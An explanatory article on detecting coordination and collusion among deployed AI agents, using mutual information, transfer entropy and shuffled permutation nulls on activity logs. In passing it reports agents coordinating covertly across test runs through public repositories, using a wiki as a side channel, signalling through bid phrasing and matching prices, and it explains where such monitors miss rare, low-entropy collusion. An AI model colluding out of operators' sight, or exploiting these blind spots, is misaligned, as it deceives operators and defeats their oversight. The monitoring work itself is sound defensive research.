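# Detecting coordination among deployed AI agents with mutual information and shuffled nulls

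## What the test asks

Mutual information with a shuffled null is a statistical test of whether two records of activity are related. It can be used to detect coordination among AI agents, meaning that they adjust their actions to one another, through messages or by watching what the others do. An analyst measures how many bits of information one agent's log carries about another's, then compares the result with the same measurement on copies of the data that have been shuffled to break any link in time.

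An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that chooses its own steps toward a goal set by a person. Many agents act in several places at once. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live agents, could use email, the chat service Discord, files and a command line, and they kept their memory between sessions. A channel is a place where an agent acts and leaves a record, such as email, a code repository, a market or a wiki. An action stream is the time-ordered record of one agent's actions on one channel.

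Operators want to detect coordination from logs because logs are often all they have. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that a company cannot look inside the models another company runs. Each agent can also look harmless by itself. For example, supplier agents from rival firms could use the phrasing or timing of their bids to settle who wins each auction, while every individual bid remains defensible. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), therefore lists monitoring across all agents' actions among the controls for shared environments. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and *Quantifying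 Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses an incident in which agents turned a wiki into a side channel. Coordination can also be welcome, as when two coding agents split a job. Collusion is the narrower case in which coordination serves the agents at others' expense and against their operators' intentions.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

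H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. An agent that acts at random in one minute out of ten falls in between, at about 0.47 bits per minute, since anyone who guesses "no action" will be right nine times in ten. The entropy of one stream taken alone is its marginal entropy. The joint entropy H(X,Y) comes from the same formula, applied to pairs of values.

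Mutual information is the amount by which the two marginal entropies together exceed the joint entropy:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Two fair coins flipped independently each have an entropy of 1 bit. Their four joint outcomes are equally likely, so the pair has an entropy of 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If the second coin always lands the same way as the first, each coin still has an entropy of 1 bit, but only two joint outcomes remain. The joint entropy is then 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, because seeing one coin removes all uncertainty about the other.

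Coins that always land on opposite sides also have a mutual information of 1 bit. Two agents that avoid acting in the same minute will therefore show dependence, just as two that act together will. Swapping X and Y leaves the formula unchanged, so mutual information can't show which agent leads and which follows. It is more general than an ordinary correlation coefficient. It is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, so any form of dependence makes it positive, and it works on categories that have no numerical order, such as which tool an agent called.

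### What chance alone produces

Because real logs are finite, the estimated mutual information is almost never exactly zero, even when agents act independently. Suppose two independent fair coins each land heads five times in ten flips. The estimate would be zero only if both landed heads together in 2.5 flips, which is impossible. If they land heads together in three flips, the estimate is about 0.03 bits, by chance alone. An analyst needs to know how large an estimate chance tends to produce before treating a positive one as evidence of coordination.

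The test's null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that the two streams are independent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. An analyst who flags every pair with a p-value below 0.05 will wrongly report dependence (a false positive) for about one in twenty independent pairs, provided that the shuffled copies behave as unconnected agents would. The probability that two agents are unconnected also depends on how common coordination is, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this probability is 1 percent.

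### The five steps

An invented example, with agent A on one channel and agent B on another, makes the procedure concrete.

1. Log every action, with the agent, the channel and the time.
2. Discretise the record: cut time into bins and give each stream a value in each bin, such as 1 for "acted" and 0 for "did not act". Over 1,000 one-minute bins, A acts in 100, B acts in 100, and both act in 30.
3. Estimate the mutual information from these counts. Independent streams with the same rates would coincide in about 10 bins (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), and the formula converts the gap between 10 and 30 into bits.
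4. Shuffle one stream in time and estimate again, many times over. Each rearranged copy is a surrogate, and the spread of values across the surrogates is the shuffled null.
5. Compare the real value with that spread. If about 1 percent of the surrogates reach it, the p-value is about 0.01.

### Which two streams

The calculation is the same for any two streams, but what a positive result means depends on which two the analyst paired. Researchers have used three pairings, and it is easy to interpret a result from one as if it came from another.

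A within-agent pairing compares one agent's streams on two channels, such as its emails and its commits to a code repository. Dependence between them indicates that the agent's activities are related. This pairing is the least informative about coordination because any agent with one task and a memory will show dependence. For example, an agent fixing a bug writes to the person who reported it, commits a patch and edits the documentation within the hour, so its streams would be dependent even if no other agent existed.

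In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of simulated agents to play small payoff games in which each could send the other a message before acting. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. When they repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the recipient saw it, so that no message could influence the recipient, the mutual information was still 0.198. Message and action were related because the same network layers within the agent produced both; with separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that informative messages don't guarantee communication, since the receiver may be ignoring them.

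In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 model play thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The messages of agents with benevolent and neutral instructions carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits about their own next moves, while those of agents instructed to deceive carried 0.02 bits. The deceivers promised cooperation in most rounds whatever they went on to do, so their promises predicted almost nothing. A within-agent score can therefore be lowest for the agent an operator most wants to catch. A high score doesn't show honesty either, because an agent that always announced the opposite of its next move would score as high as an honest one.

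The test bears on coordination only when it pairs data from different agents, such as A's messages and B's purchases. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, found that mutual information between players' actions is a good indicator of collusion in competitive games. Dependence between the paired data indicates that something links the two agents. They may be exchanging messages, observing each other's public actions, or sharing a workload, in which common tasks, schedules, triggers or inputs make them act alike without any contact.

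Two agents can have zero mutual information and still depend on each other. Lowe and colleagues describe a player who always announces its move truthfully to a second player, who always picks the best reply. If the payoffs change at random every round, each of the second player's two actions is the best reply to a given announcement half the time. Over many rounds, the mutual information between announcement and reply is therefore zero, even though the second player uses every announcement. An analyst can detect the dependence only by also knowing the payoffs.

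An output–outcome pairing relates what an agent produced to what happened afterwards, across many runs. Ghanem proposes it for detecting covert collusion, where X summarises an agent's output in a round and Y is an outcome such as the winner of an auction, and expects their mutual information to be near zero when nobody colludes. That expectation is reasonable only for features of the output that should have no bearing on the outcome. Price, for example, predicts the winner even in an honest auction, because low bids win. If the wording of a bid predicts the winner, the output may be carrying a signal that somebody acts on, or the cheapest supplier may have a recognisable writing style.

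### Influence or common cause

A between-agent result that passes the comparison with shuffled copies does not show what caused the dependence. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events A and B occur together more often than chance allows, either A causes B, B causes A, or the two have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor then falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights the probability is 0.1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9 percent of nights. Instead, both are ill on 7.3 percent, even though neither infects the other.

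The dependence disappears when only the nights with tainted food are counted. Both actors fall ill on 64 percent of those nights, which is exactly the product of their individual rates (0.8 × 0.8), and the joint rate on the other nights is also the product of the individual rates. Reichenbach called this "screening off", because the common cause screens off one illness from the other. This suggests measuring the dependence between agents again among periods with the same workload. But if there are two separate common causes, holding one fixed leaves the dependence that comes from the other, so an analyst who has accounted for a shared schedule may still be seeing the effect of shared inputs.

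Common causes can be very hard to spot from the streams themselves. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite the finding that power grids on five continents share a faint one-minute pulse in their frequency because battery backup units run self-tests by the clock. Language-model agents can also behave alike because many of them are copies of one model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes writing workshops in which agents with no guidance on subject matter titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission" in several different runs. This sameness does not raise mutual information by itself, since a title that never varied would leave nothing to predict. Mutual information rises when similar agents respond alike to something that changes, such as a queue of incoming requests.

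Anthropic also observed agents that adjusted to one another. In a simulated market with no direct means of communication, sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Two sellers that independently followed the same wholesale cost could produce equally high mutual information. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing what one agent sends and watching whether the other acts differently. Lowe and colleagues did this with their trained agents and found that changing the message made practically no difference in 89 percent of the two-action games. An operator who has only logs cannot run such an experiment.

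Finding dependence also doesn't identify which particular acts are related. Of the 30 minutes in which A and B both act, we would expect about 10 by chance, but the mutual information doesn't show which ones.

In records collected over time, high mutual information may not even reflect a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London. Both have risen over the past few centuries, so they tend to be high in the same years, though nobody supposes that they are connected. A shuffle that treats successive years as independent draws from a fixed distribution will make these unrelated trends look linked. Learning agents drift in a similar way. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a directed measure related to mutual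 information to pairs of agents from separate runs that had never interacted. Ordinary shuffling flagged them as influencing one another in up to 100 percent of tests.

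## From activity logs to an estimate of mutual information

Each entry in an activity log records one action by one agent at one time, but estimating mutual information requires two sequences of symbols paired by position. To convert the log into these sequences, an analyst has to choose categories of action, a bin width and a lag, and align the clocks of different channels. Any of these steps can hide real dependence or introduce spurious dependence.

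### Turning events into symbols

The coarsest coding, used in the running example, records only whether an agent acted (1) or not (0) in each minute. Suppose A posts a message every minute that reads "up" or "down" at random, and B buys after every "up" and sells after every "down". Both streams then contain only 1s, so their entropy and mutual information are zero. The same logs give 1 bit per minute if the coding distinguishes "up" from "down" and buying from selling.

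Splitting categories more finely can't lower the true mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that processing one variable, for example by merging its categories, never raises the information it shares with another. This rule applies to true probabilities, but an estimate from a finite log grows with the number of categories even when the streams are unrelated, as shown below.

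The number of bins can noticeably change the results. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had language-model agents work in groups of ten, with each agent proposing a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents were told only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl measured how much pairs of agents jointly revealed about their next guesses that neither revealed alone. About 32 percent of groups had a significant result when guesses were sorted into two bins, compared with 20 percent when they were sorted into three.

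Bin width has similar effects. If A acts at random moments and B always replies 30 seconds later, half of the replies land in the same one-minute bin as A's action and half land in the next. An analyst who compares only simultaneous bins misses the second half. Ten-minute bins would catch 95 percent of the replies but would also produce many more coincidences. In the running example each agent acts in one minute out of ten, so two independent agents would both be active in about 42 percent of ten-minute bins, against 1 percent of one-minute bins. The analyst would also have only 100 bins instead of 1,000. Wide bins also hide the order of events. *Entropy and Transfer Entropy* (2018), a study of the Dow Jones index before the 1997 Asian crisis, points out that binning mixes earlier and later events in one interval, which makes it hard to tell what led to what. A bin about as long as the typical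 response delay is a reasonable starting point.

The estimate also depends on the period studied. Suppose A and B work independently for 1,000 minutes and both act in exactly the 10 bins that chance predicts, so the estimate is zero. Now add 1,000 minutes of night, when both are switched off. The estimate rises to 0.0016 bits, because an action by A now indicates that it is daytime, when B can act too. A standard significance test would flag even this small value. Dropping the hours when the agents can't act removes the problem.

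To look for delayed replies, the analyst slides B's stream back by ℓ bins, so that A's symbol at time t sits beside B's symbol at time t + ℓ. The result is the time-delayed mutual information, I(A_t; B_{t+ℓ}). In a game with rounds, such as Riedl's, a lag of one round is a natural choice. Live agents may take seconds to answer a chat message and hours to answer a pull request, and a single lag will miss whatever falls outside it. (Trying many lags and keeping the best one raises the rate of false positives.)

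Clocks that disagree can introduce a false lag between channels. If the mail server's clock runs two minutes ahead of the code repository's, an agent that responds to an email with a commit within a minute will appear to have made the commit before the email was sent. Timestamps can also create false coincidences. If two channels write their logs in hourly batches and stamp each entry with the time of writing, every agent will appear to act on the hour. The analyst can check the alignment by comparing the timestamps of an event that both channels recorded, such as an automatic notification.

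### Counting fast responses instead

Instead of using bins, one can check whether A acted within a set window before each action by B. A one-minute window would catch all the 30-second replies above, even if they fell in the next bin. The count also distinguishes B following A from A following B.

In *Teams Without Teams*, Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026) computed both kinds of measure on more than 10 million human edits to Wikipedia's medical articles. For the window measure, they counted an edit as a rapid response if a different editor had edited the same article in the previous six hours. They chose six hours after trying windows from 1 to 24 hours. For the binned measure, they took the share of active hours in which at least two editors worked on the article. Both measures need only an actor and a timestamp for every action, which most agent logs contain.

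The share of rapid responses rose from about 10 percent in months with 11 to 30 edits to about 45 percent in months with more than 100. This share would rise with activity even without coordination, so the increase is not evidence that busy articles are better coordinated. If other people's edits fell at random times in a 30-day month, the chance of at least one in the preceding six hours would be 15 percent with 20 edits and 57 percent with 100. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues therefore compare each month only with months of similar activity when they calculate their overall score.

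Like mutual information, a response count needs a baseline, and an analyst can apply the same shuffle test to it. A response count is easier to explain to an operator and suits cases where the suspected behaviour is a quick reaction. Mutual information is better when the form of the dependence is unknown, because it is also sensitive to what the agents did and to actions that one agent withheld.

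### The running example in full

The counts already given for A and B fix every other cell of the table.

| | B acts | B does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| A does not act | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Dividing by 1,000 turns the counts into probabilities. Each stream taken alone has an entropy of

H(A) = H(B) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

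The joint entropy has one term for each of the four inner cells:

H(A,B) = −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 2 × 0.07 log₂ 0.07 − 0.83 log₂ 0.83 ≈ 0.912 bits.

The mutual information is therefore 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.912 ≈ 0.026 bits per minute.

Mutual information can also be written as a sum over the four cells, which shows where the dependence comes from. Each cell contributes its probability times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the one expected under independence. Individual contributions can be negative, although their sum is never negative. Minutes in which both agents act are three times as common as independence predicts and contribute +0.048 bits. Minutes in which neither acts contribute +0.029 bits. The two kinds of minute in which only one agent acts are rarer than expected and contribute −0.025 bits each.

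When actions are rare, their mutual information is small even if they are strongly associated. Here it is 0.026 bits, only about 5.5 percent of B's entropy, yet B acts in 30 percent of the minutes in which A acts and in just under 8 percent of the others.

### Why the estimate is too high

The calculation used observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, which gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate. For entropy, this estimate is too low on average, because a small sample misses some rare outcomes and so looks less varied than its source. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof. The curve −p log p is concave, so when the observed frequency varies around the true p, the curve's average height is less than its height at p. For K categories and N observations, the shortfall is approximately (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

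Mutual information combines three entropies. With a categories in one stream and b in the other, the joint table has ab cells, so the joint entropy has the largest shortfall, and the formula subtracts it. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, adds up the three errors:

[(ab − 1) − (a − 1) − (b − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

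The estimate is too high by about this much. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains the effect with a neuron that responds to several stimuli. With only a few trials, its responses to two stimuli will differ by chance, so the neuron will seem to distinguish the stimuli better than it does.

In the running example, a and b are both 2 and N is 1,000, so the bias is only 0.0007 bits. The bias grows quickly with the number of categories. If two agents each have ten kinds of action and act independently over 500 bins, their true mutual information is zero, but the estimate will average about (9 × 9)/(2 × 500 × 0.693) ≈ 0.12 bits. That is more than four times the estimate for A and B. In Bâ's motor insurance example, with three age classes of driver, four classes of claim severity and 100 policyholders, the bias is about three times the true mutual information.

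The same theory gives a quick significance test. If the streams are independent, 2N ln 2 times the plug-in estimate follows approximately a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom. With two categories per stream, an analyst testing at the 5 percent level rejects independence when this statistic exceeds 3.84. In the running example, it is about 36. But the test treats the 1,000 minutes as separate draws, and an agent active in one minute is often active in the next, so the test can reject independence far too often.

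The best-known correction for the bias is the Miller–Madow estimator. It adds (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy, where m is the number of categories that actually occur in the sample, as *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) sets out. Papadopoulos and Psannis write the resulting change in mutual information as

(m_X + m_Y − m_XY − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where m_XY counts the occupied cells of the joint table. In the running example all four cells are occupied, and the correction lowers the estimate from 0.0260 to 0.0253 bits. Corrected estimates can fall below zero, which true mutual information can't. Papadopoulos and Psannis got slightly negative values in 19 of 400 measurements and recommend treating anything around 0.0001 bits as zero.

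The Miller–Madow correction works when most cells have plenty of observations and fails badly when they don't. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to measurements on neural networks. When patterns recurred often in the sample, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When repeats were scarcer, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits. Negative values are clearly invalid, but the paper also found that other corrections failed without an obvious sign. If a table has more cells than the log has bins, merging categories is safer than applying a correction.

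The Jeffreys correction, which Riedl used, adds half a count to every cell before computing the frequencies, so that no cell is empty. This pulls the table towards uniformity. With ten equally common categories per agent and 500 bins, it would reduce the average spurious value from about 0.12 to roughly 0.10 bits. But in the running example it raises the estimate slightly, from 0.0260 to 0.0264 bits, because half a count increases the cell with 30 joint actions proportionally more than the other cells. The correction is a poor remedy for upward bias when agents are idle most of the time.

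Neither correction affects the test much, because estimates from the shuffled copies have most of the same bias. The corrections matter when an analyst reports how strong a dependence is or ranks pairs of agents whose streams have different numbers of categories.

### A ceiling on the score

Mutual information can't exceed the smaller of the two marginal entropies. This follows from the definition, because the joint entropy is at least as large as either marginal entropy. An agent that nearly always does the same thing has almost no entropy, so it can't have high mutual information with any partner.

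Papadopoulos and Psannis encountered this case in a game where players choose whether to contribute to a common pool. One group of agents, which they evolved in simulation, contributed in only 0.3 percent of rounds. The entropy of such an agent's actions was about 0.030 bits, so the mutual information between its observations and actions could not exceed that, whatever rule it followed.

Raw scores are therefore not comparable between pairs. If two agents each act in only 3 of 1,000 minutes, and always in the same 3, their mutual information is about 0.030 bits, barely more than that of A and B, who coincide in under a third of their actions. Dividing by the smaller marginal entropy separates the cases: the rare pair reaches 100 percent of its ceiling, while A and B reach 5.5 percent. However, the 100 percent rests on only three events. Reporting the marginal entropies next to the mutual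 information lets a reader distinguish a low score between two high-entropy agents, which suggests near-independence, from a low score that involves an agent whose entropy is too low to allow a high one. Agents that collude once a month over something important will probably fall in the second group.

### Direction and an agent's own past

Time-delayed mutual information measures how much A's current action tells us about B's later action, but it can be high even when B's own past behavior explains what B does. Suppose A and B both act only on even minutes, each following its own timer. The time-delayed mutual information at a lag of one minute is 1 bit, because A's current symbol perfectly predicts B's next one, but B's current symbol predicts it just as well.

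Transfer entropy counts only what A adds to B's own past. With one step of history for each agent, it is

T(A→B) = I(B_{t+1}; A_t | B_t) = H(B_{t+1} | B_t) − H(B_{t+1} | B_t, A_t).

The vertical bar means "given". The first entropy is the uncertainty about B's next action when B's present action is known, and the second is the uncertainty when A's present action is also known. The difference is a conditional mutual information. It is zero for the two agents on timers, because once B's present action is known, knowing A's doesn't reduce the uncertainty any further.

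Conditioning can also reveal a link that simple mutual information misses. Suppose B switches between buying and selling whenever A sends a certain message, and A sends it at random half the time. Knowing whether A sent the message doesn't help predict whether B will buy next unless B's present action is also known, in which case the prediction is certain. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit, while the time-delayed mutual information is zero.

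Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy can differ between the two directions, from A to B and from B to A, but it still measures prediction. In the contribution game, Papadopoulos and Psannis found transfer entropies of about 0.1 bits in each direction between two learning agents, although neither could see what the other did. The agents were linked through the number of players who had contributed in the previous round, which was public and was all that each agent saw.

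Conditioning requires a larger table, with C^(k+l+1) cells for C symbols, k steps of A's past and l steps of B's. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, shows how severe the resulting bias can be. For pairs of two-symbol series with three steps of history each (128 cells), heavy random scrambling should have brought the transfer entropy close to zero, but it was still about 35 percent of its maximum at a length of 100 steps and about 5 percent at 1,000 steps. With 25 symbols and one step of history, it did not fall below 20 to 25 percent even at 10,000 steps.

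Kirkley's remedy subtracts from transfer entropy the extra information needed to describe the larger table that comes from including A's past. If this extra information takes more bits than A's past saves in predicting B, the "reduced" transfer entropy is negative and the analyst concludes that there is no detectable influence, without running any shuffles. The choice of method changed the conclusions for 18 air-quality stations in Hong Kong. Ordinary transfer entropy with a permutation test found 93 directed links at the 5 percent level and 32 after a strict correction for multiple tests. The reduced measure was more conservative than either.

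Directed information removes the need to choose one lag. It uses everything A did before each of B's actions, conditions on everything B did before, and averages over time:

(1/T) Σₜ I(A₁,…,A_{t−1}; B_t | B₁,…,B_{t−1}).

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) uses whole histories rather than a fixed lag, because a fixed lag breaks down when delays vary. There are too many possible histories to tabulate (20 minutes of activity, logged as a 1 or 0 each minute, has over a million), so the paper summarises each history with a short window or a neural network's internal state.

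Tessera and colleagues trained agents on 37 cooperative game scenarios and measured both same-step coupling and directed information between the agents' actions. Directed information exceeded its baseline in 30 scenarios, and same-step coupling did so in 24. In ten scenarios, only directed information exceeded its baseline, so an analyst who looked only at simultaneous actions would have missed the influence there. However, the criteria behind these counts were lenient. The study counted any value above the average of its shuffled data, which unconnected agents would exceed about half the time, and it used the highest value across agents and training methods.

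For most agent logs, time-delayed mutual information with a few plausible lags is the sensible first measure. Transfer entropy with one step of history requires a larger table, but it is justified when the agents have strong rhythms of their own or when the operator needs to know which agent leads. Directed information is useful only when the logs are long and the delays vary too much for a fixed lag. All three are usually computed from binned data, but binning isn't required. *Transfer entropy in continuous time* (2016) defines transfer entropy directly for streams of timed events, such as neuron firings, which closely resemble the log of an agent that acts occasionally.

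### Prices, response times and text

Some of what agents produce has no natural categories. An analyst can cut prices or response times into bins, but this throws away detail and makes the answer depend on where the cuts fall. The Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, usually called KSG, works on the numbers directly. It plots each pair (x, y) as a point and measures the distance to the point's kth nearest neighbour. It then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). If the variables are unrelated, many points will be close in x but far off in y, and the counts will be large. If they are strongly related, the points that are close in one are mostly close in the other, and the counts stay near k. The estimate, in units of 1.44 bits, is

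I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm.

The estimate is an average over points, so an analyst can also see which points contribute most, as *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012) notes for the related estimator of transfer entropy. An investigator can start reading the log at those points. KSG suits a few continuous measurements per agent. Papadopoulos and Psannis say that its variance grows rapidly with each added dimension. They give 20 dimensions as a rule-of-thumb limit and say that applied work often sets the limit nearer 10.

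The text of a message, turned into numbers by a language model, has hundreds of dimensions. Neural estimators are meant for such data. The best known, MINE, trains a network T to give high scores to pairs that really occurred together and low scores to pairs matched at random. The estimate is the highest value the network can reach of

(average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over random pairs).

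A network that has learned poorly underestimates mutual information, so a low estimate doesn't show that two streams are unrelated. InfoNCE, a relative of MINE, trains the network to pick a sample's true partner out of K candidates. Its estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates. The estimate also depends on choices such as when to stop training. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) proposes a routine for catching errors: stop training early by a set rule, repeat the estimate on smaller subsamples to see whether it drifts with sample size, and report a confidence interval.

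Recent comparisons don't support choosing the most elaborate estimator by default. Foresti and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour, classifier-based and diffusion-based estimators on synthetic and image data for which the true mutual information was known. They found "no universal winner", as each class beat the others in some settings. *NMINE* (2026) reports that a neural estimator of normalised mutual information was more accurate than a KSG-based one on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions, but tests on nonlinear dependence are still to come. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) compared neural estimators on Gaussian data, film reviews and images of digits, and its own variant of InfoNCE tracked the true values most closely.

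The true values in that last comparison ran from 2 to 10 bits. An estimator off by 0.1 bits would have looked excellent there, but that error is four times the whole signal between A and B. When actions fall into a handful of categories, the plug-in estimate takes less computation and is easier to check. A neural estimator is worth using when the suspected signal is in the wording and the operator has many thousands of messages. With fewer messages, sorting them into a few types and counting will probably give a more trustworthy answer.

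## The shuffled null and what it preserves

The estimate of 0.026 bits for A and B needs a baseline, and a permutation test gets one from the data:

1. Compute the mutual information of the two streams as logged.
2. Put B's symbols into a random order, leave A's stream as it is, and compute the mutual information again.
3. Repeat until there are M surrogates, and count the number r that score at least as high as the real data.
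4. Report p = (1 + r)/(M + 1).

If 9 of 999 surrogates match or exceed the real value, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. When comparing simultaneous bins, the analyst can shuffle either stream, since only the pairing matters. For transfer entropy from A to B, the analyst shuffles A's stream, because shuffling B's would also break the link between B and its own past.

### Why p is never zero

The 1 in the formula counts the real record. If the agents are independent and every order of B's stream is equally likely, the logged order is one more random order. Ignoring ties, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 scores, so it lands in the top j with probability j/(M + 1). The smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so an analyst needs at least 19 surrogates to reach 0.05 and at least 999 to reach 0.001.

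Many analysts report r/M instead, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 surrogates, r/M is at most 0.05 when r is 0 or 1, which happens for 2 in 21 independent pairs, or 9.5 percent. The error matters most when there are many tests. If a geneticist runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has an effect, and those p-values will still be zero after any correction for the number of tests. An operator who screens thousands of pairs of agents faces the same problem.

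The correct formula is decades old. According to Phipson and Smyth, Fisher described permutation tests in 1935, assuming that the analyst would go through every possible order, and Dwass examined random samples of orders in 1957. Both gave exact expressions for the p-value, but many later textbooks recommended estimating it instead. Sampling is unavoidable for A and B because there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to place B's 100 active minutes among 1,000.

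Results with the lowest possible p-value can differ greatly in strength. Papadopoulos and Psannis used 200 surrogates, so their minimum p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. All six genuine links in their contribution game had this p-value, but their transfer entropies ranged from 0.038 to 0.537 bits.

### The running example under a plain shuffle

Shuffling B's stream leaves A and B with 100 active minutes each, so the number of minutes they share determines the whole table. In a random order, this number follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its mean is 100 × 100/1,000 = 10, its variance is

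100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (900/999) ≈ 8.1,

and its standard deviation is therefore about 2.85. The real value of 30 lies seven standard deviations above the mean.

Surrogates with very few shared minutes can't reach the real score of 0.026 bits, because even one with no shared minutes scores only 0.016. A surrogate must share at least 30 minutes to reach it. The exact probability of that is about 2 in a billion, or roughly one in 500 million shuffles. An analyst who runs 999 shuffles will almost certainly see no such surrogate and will report p = 0.001.

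*Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) measures significance in "sigmas", the number of standard deviations between the real value and the surrogate mean. This needs far fewer surrogates than ranking the real value among them, but turning sigmas into a p-value requires an assumption about the shape of the null. A bell curve would give a seven-sigma result a p-value of about 2 in a trillion, which is nearly a thousand times too small for A and B. The number of shared minutes can fall only 10 below its mean but rise 90 above it, which makes large values more common than they would be under a bell curve. The paper describes ranking as the more robust method.

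A and B would have reached significance with far less overlap. Sharing 17 minutes or more, or 4 or fewer, gives a p-value below 0.05. Independent streams with these rates produce such counts only 3.4 percent of the time, and including 16 shared minutes would raise the rate to 5.1 percent. The shortfall from 5 percent is typical of discrete data. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) explains that tied values often make a permutation test slightly conservative.

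### Why being busy or varied is not enough

Shuffling can't change either marginal entropy, and the proof is short. Let B's stream be b₁, …, b_N, and let the surrogate be the same symbols in the order b_π(1), …, b_π(N), where π lists every position exactly once. Each symbol y then occurs the same number of times, n_y, in both. The entropy

H(B) = −Σ (n_y/N) log₂(n_y/N)

depends only on these counts, so it stays the same. H(A) stays the same because A's stream hasn't moved. When we subtract a surrogate's mutual information from the real one, the marginal entropies cancel:

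I_real − I_surrogate = H(A,B)_surrogate − H(A,B)_real.

Shuffling can change only the joint entropy. For A and B, the marginal entropies add up to 0.938 bits in the real data and in every surrogate. The joint entropy is 0.912 bits in the real data and averages about 0.937 bits in the surrogates. Mutual information above the null therefore can't arise merely because one agent is busy or uses many different actions. Bootstrapping, which resamples B's minutes with replacement, would not guarantee this, because the number of minutes in which B is active would typically range from 90 to 110, and B's entropy would vary with it.

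If B does the same thing in every bin, each shuffle returns the original stream and p is always 1. Papadopoulos and Psannis found this in all 1,400 pairs that included an agent with a fixed action. They did not count these pairs as correct negatives, since the test could never have flagged them.

The upward bias of the plug-in estimate largely cancels too, because the surrogates are as short as the real log and have the same categories. For the two independent agents with ten kinds of action each over 500 bins, the surrogates and the real log both have a spurious 0.12 bits on average, so the test will usually not flag the pair. *Topological Information Data Analysis* (2019) shows the same effect in the activity of 21 genes in 111 neurons. After each gene's values were shuffled separately, the information estimates did not centre on zero.

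Bâ recommends a bias-corrected estimator for testing independence, to avoid false positives. The correction is useful when an analyst compares the estimate with zero, but it does not change the p-value in a shuffle test because it subtracts the same amount from the real estimate and every surrogate.

The biases cancel less completely when the streams are strongly dependent. Suppose B copies A exactly, again with ten kinds of action over 500 bins. The real joint table has only 10 occupied cells, while a surrogate's table has close to 100. By the Miller–Madow formula, the real estimate is too low by about 0.01 bits and the surrogate estimates are too high by about 0.12 bits. The test still detects the dependence, because the real value is more than 3 bits. But an analyst who subtracts the surrogate average from the real estimate to remove the bias will slightly understate the dependence.

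### Exchangeability

The argument about ranks depends on every order of the symbols in B's stream being equally likely when the agents are unconnected. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card limits what can follow. A test of whether two streams are independent needs only one of them to be exchangeable, so if B acts at random moments, the test is valid even if A acts in bursts.

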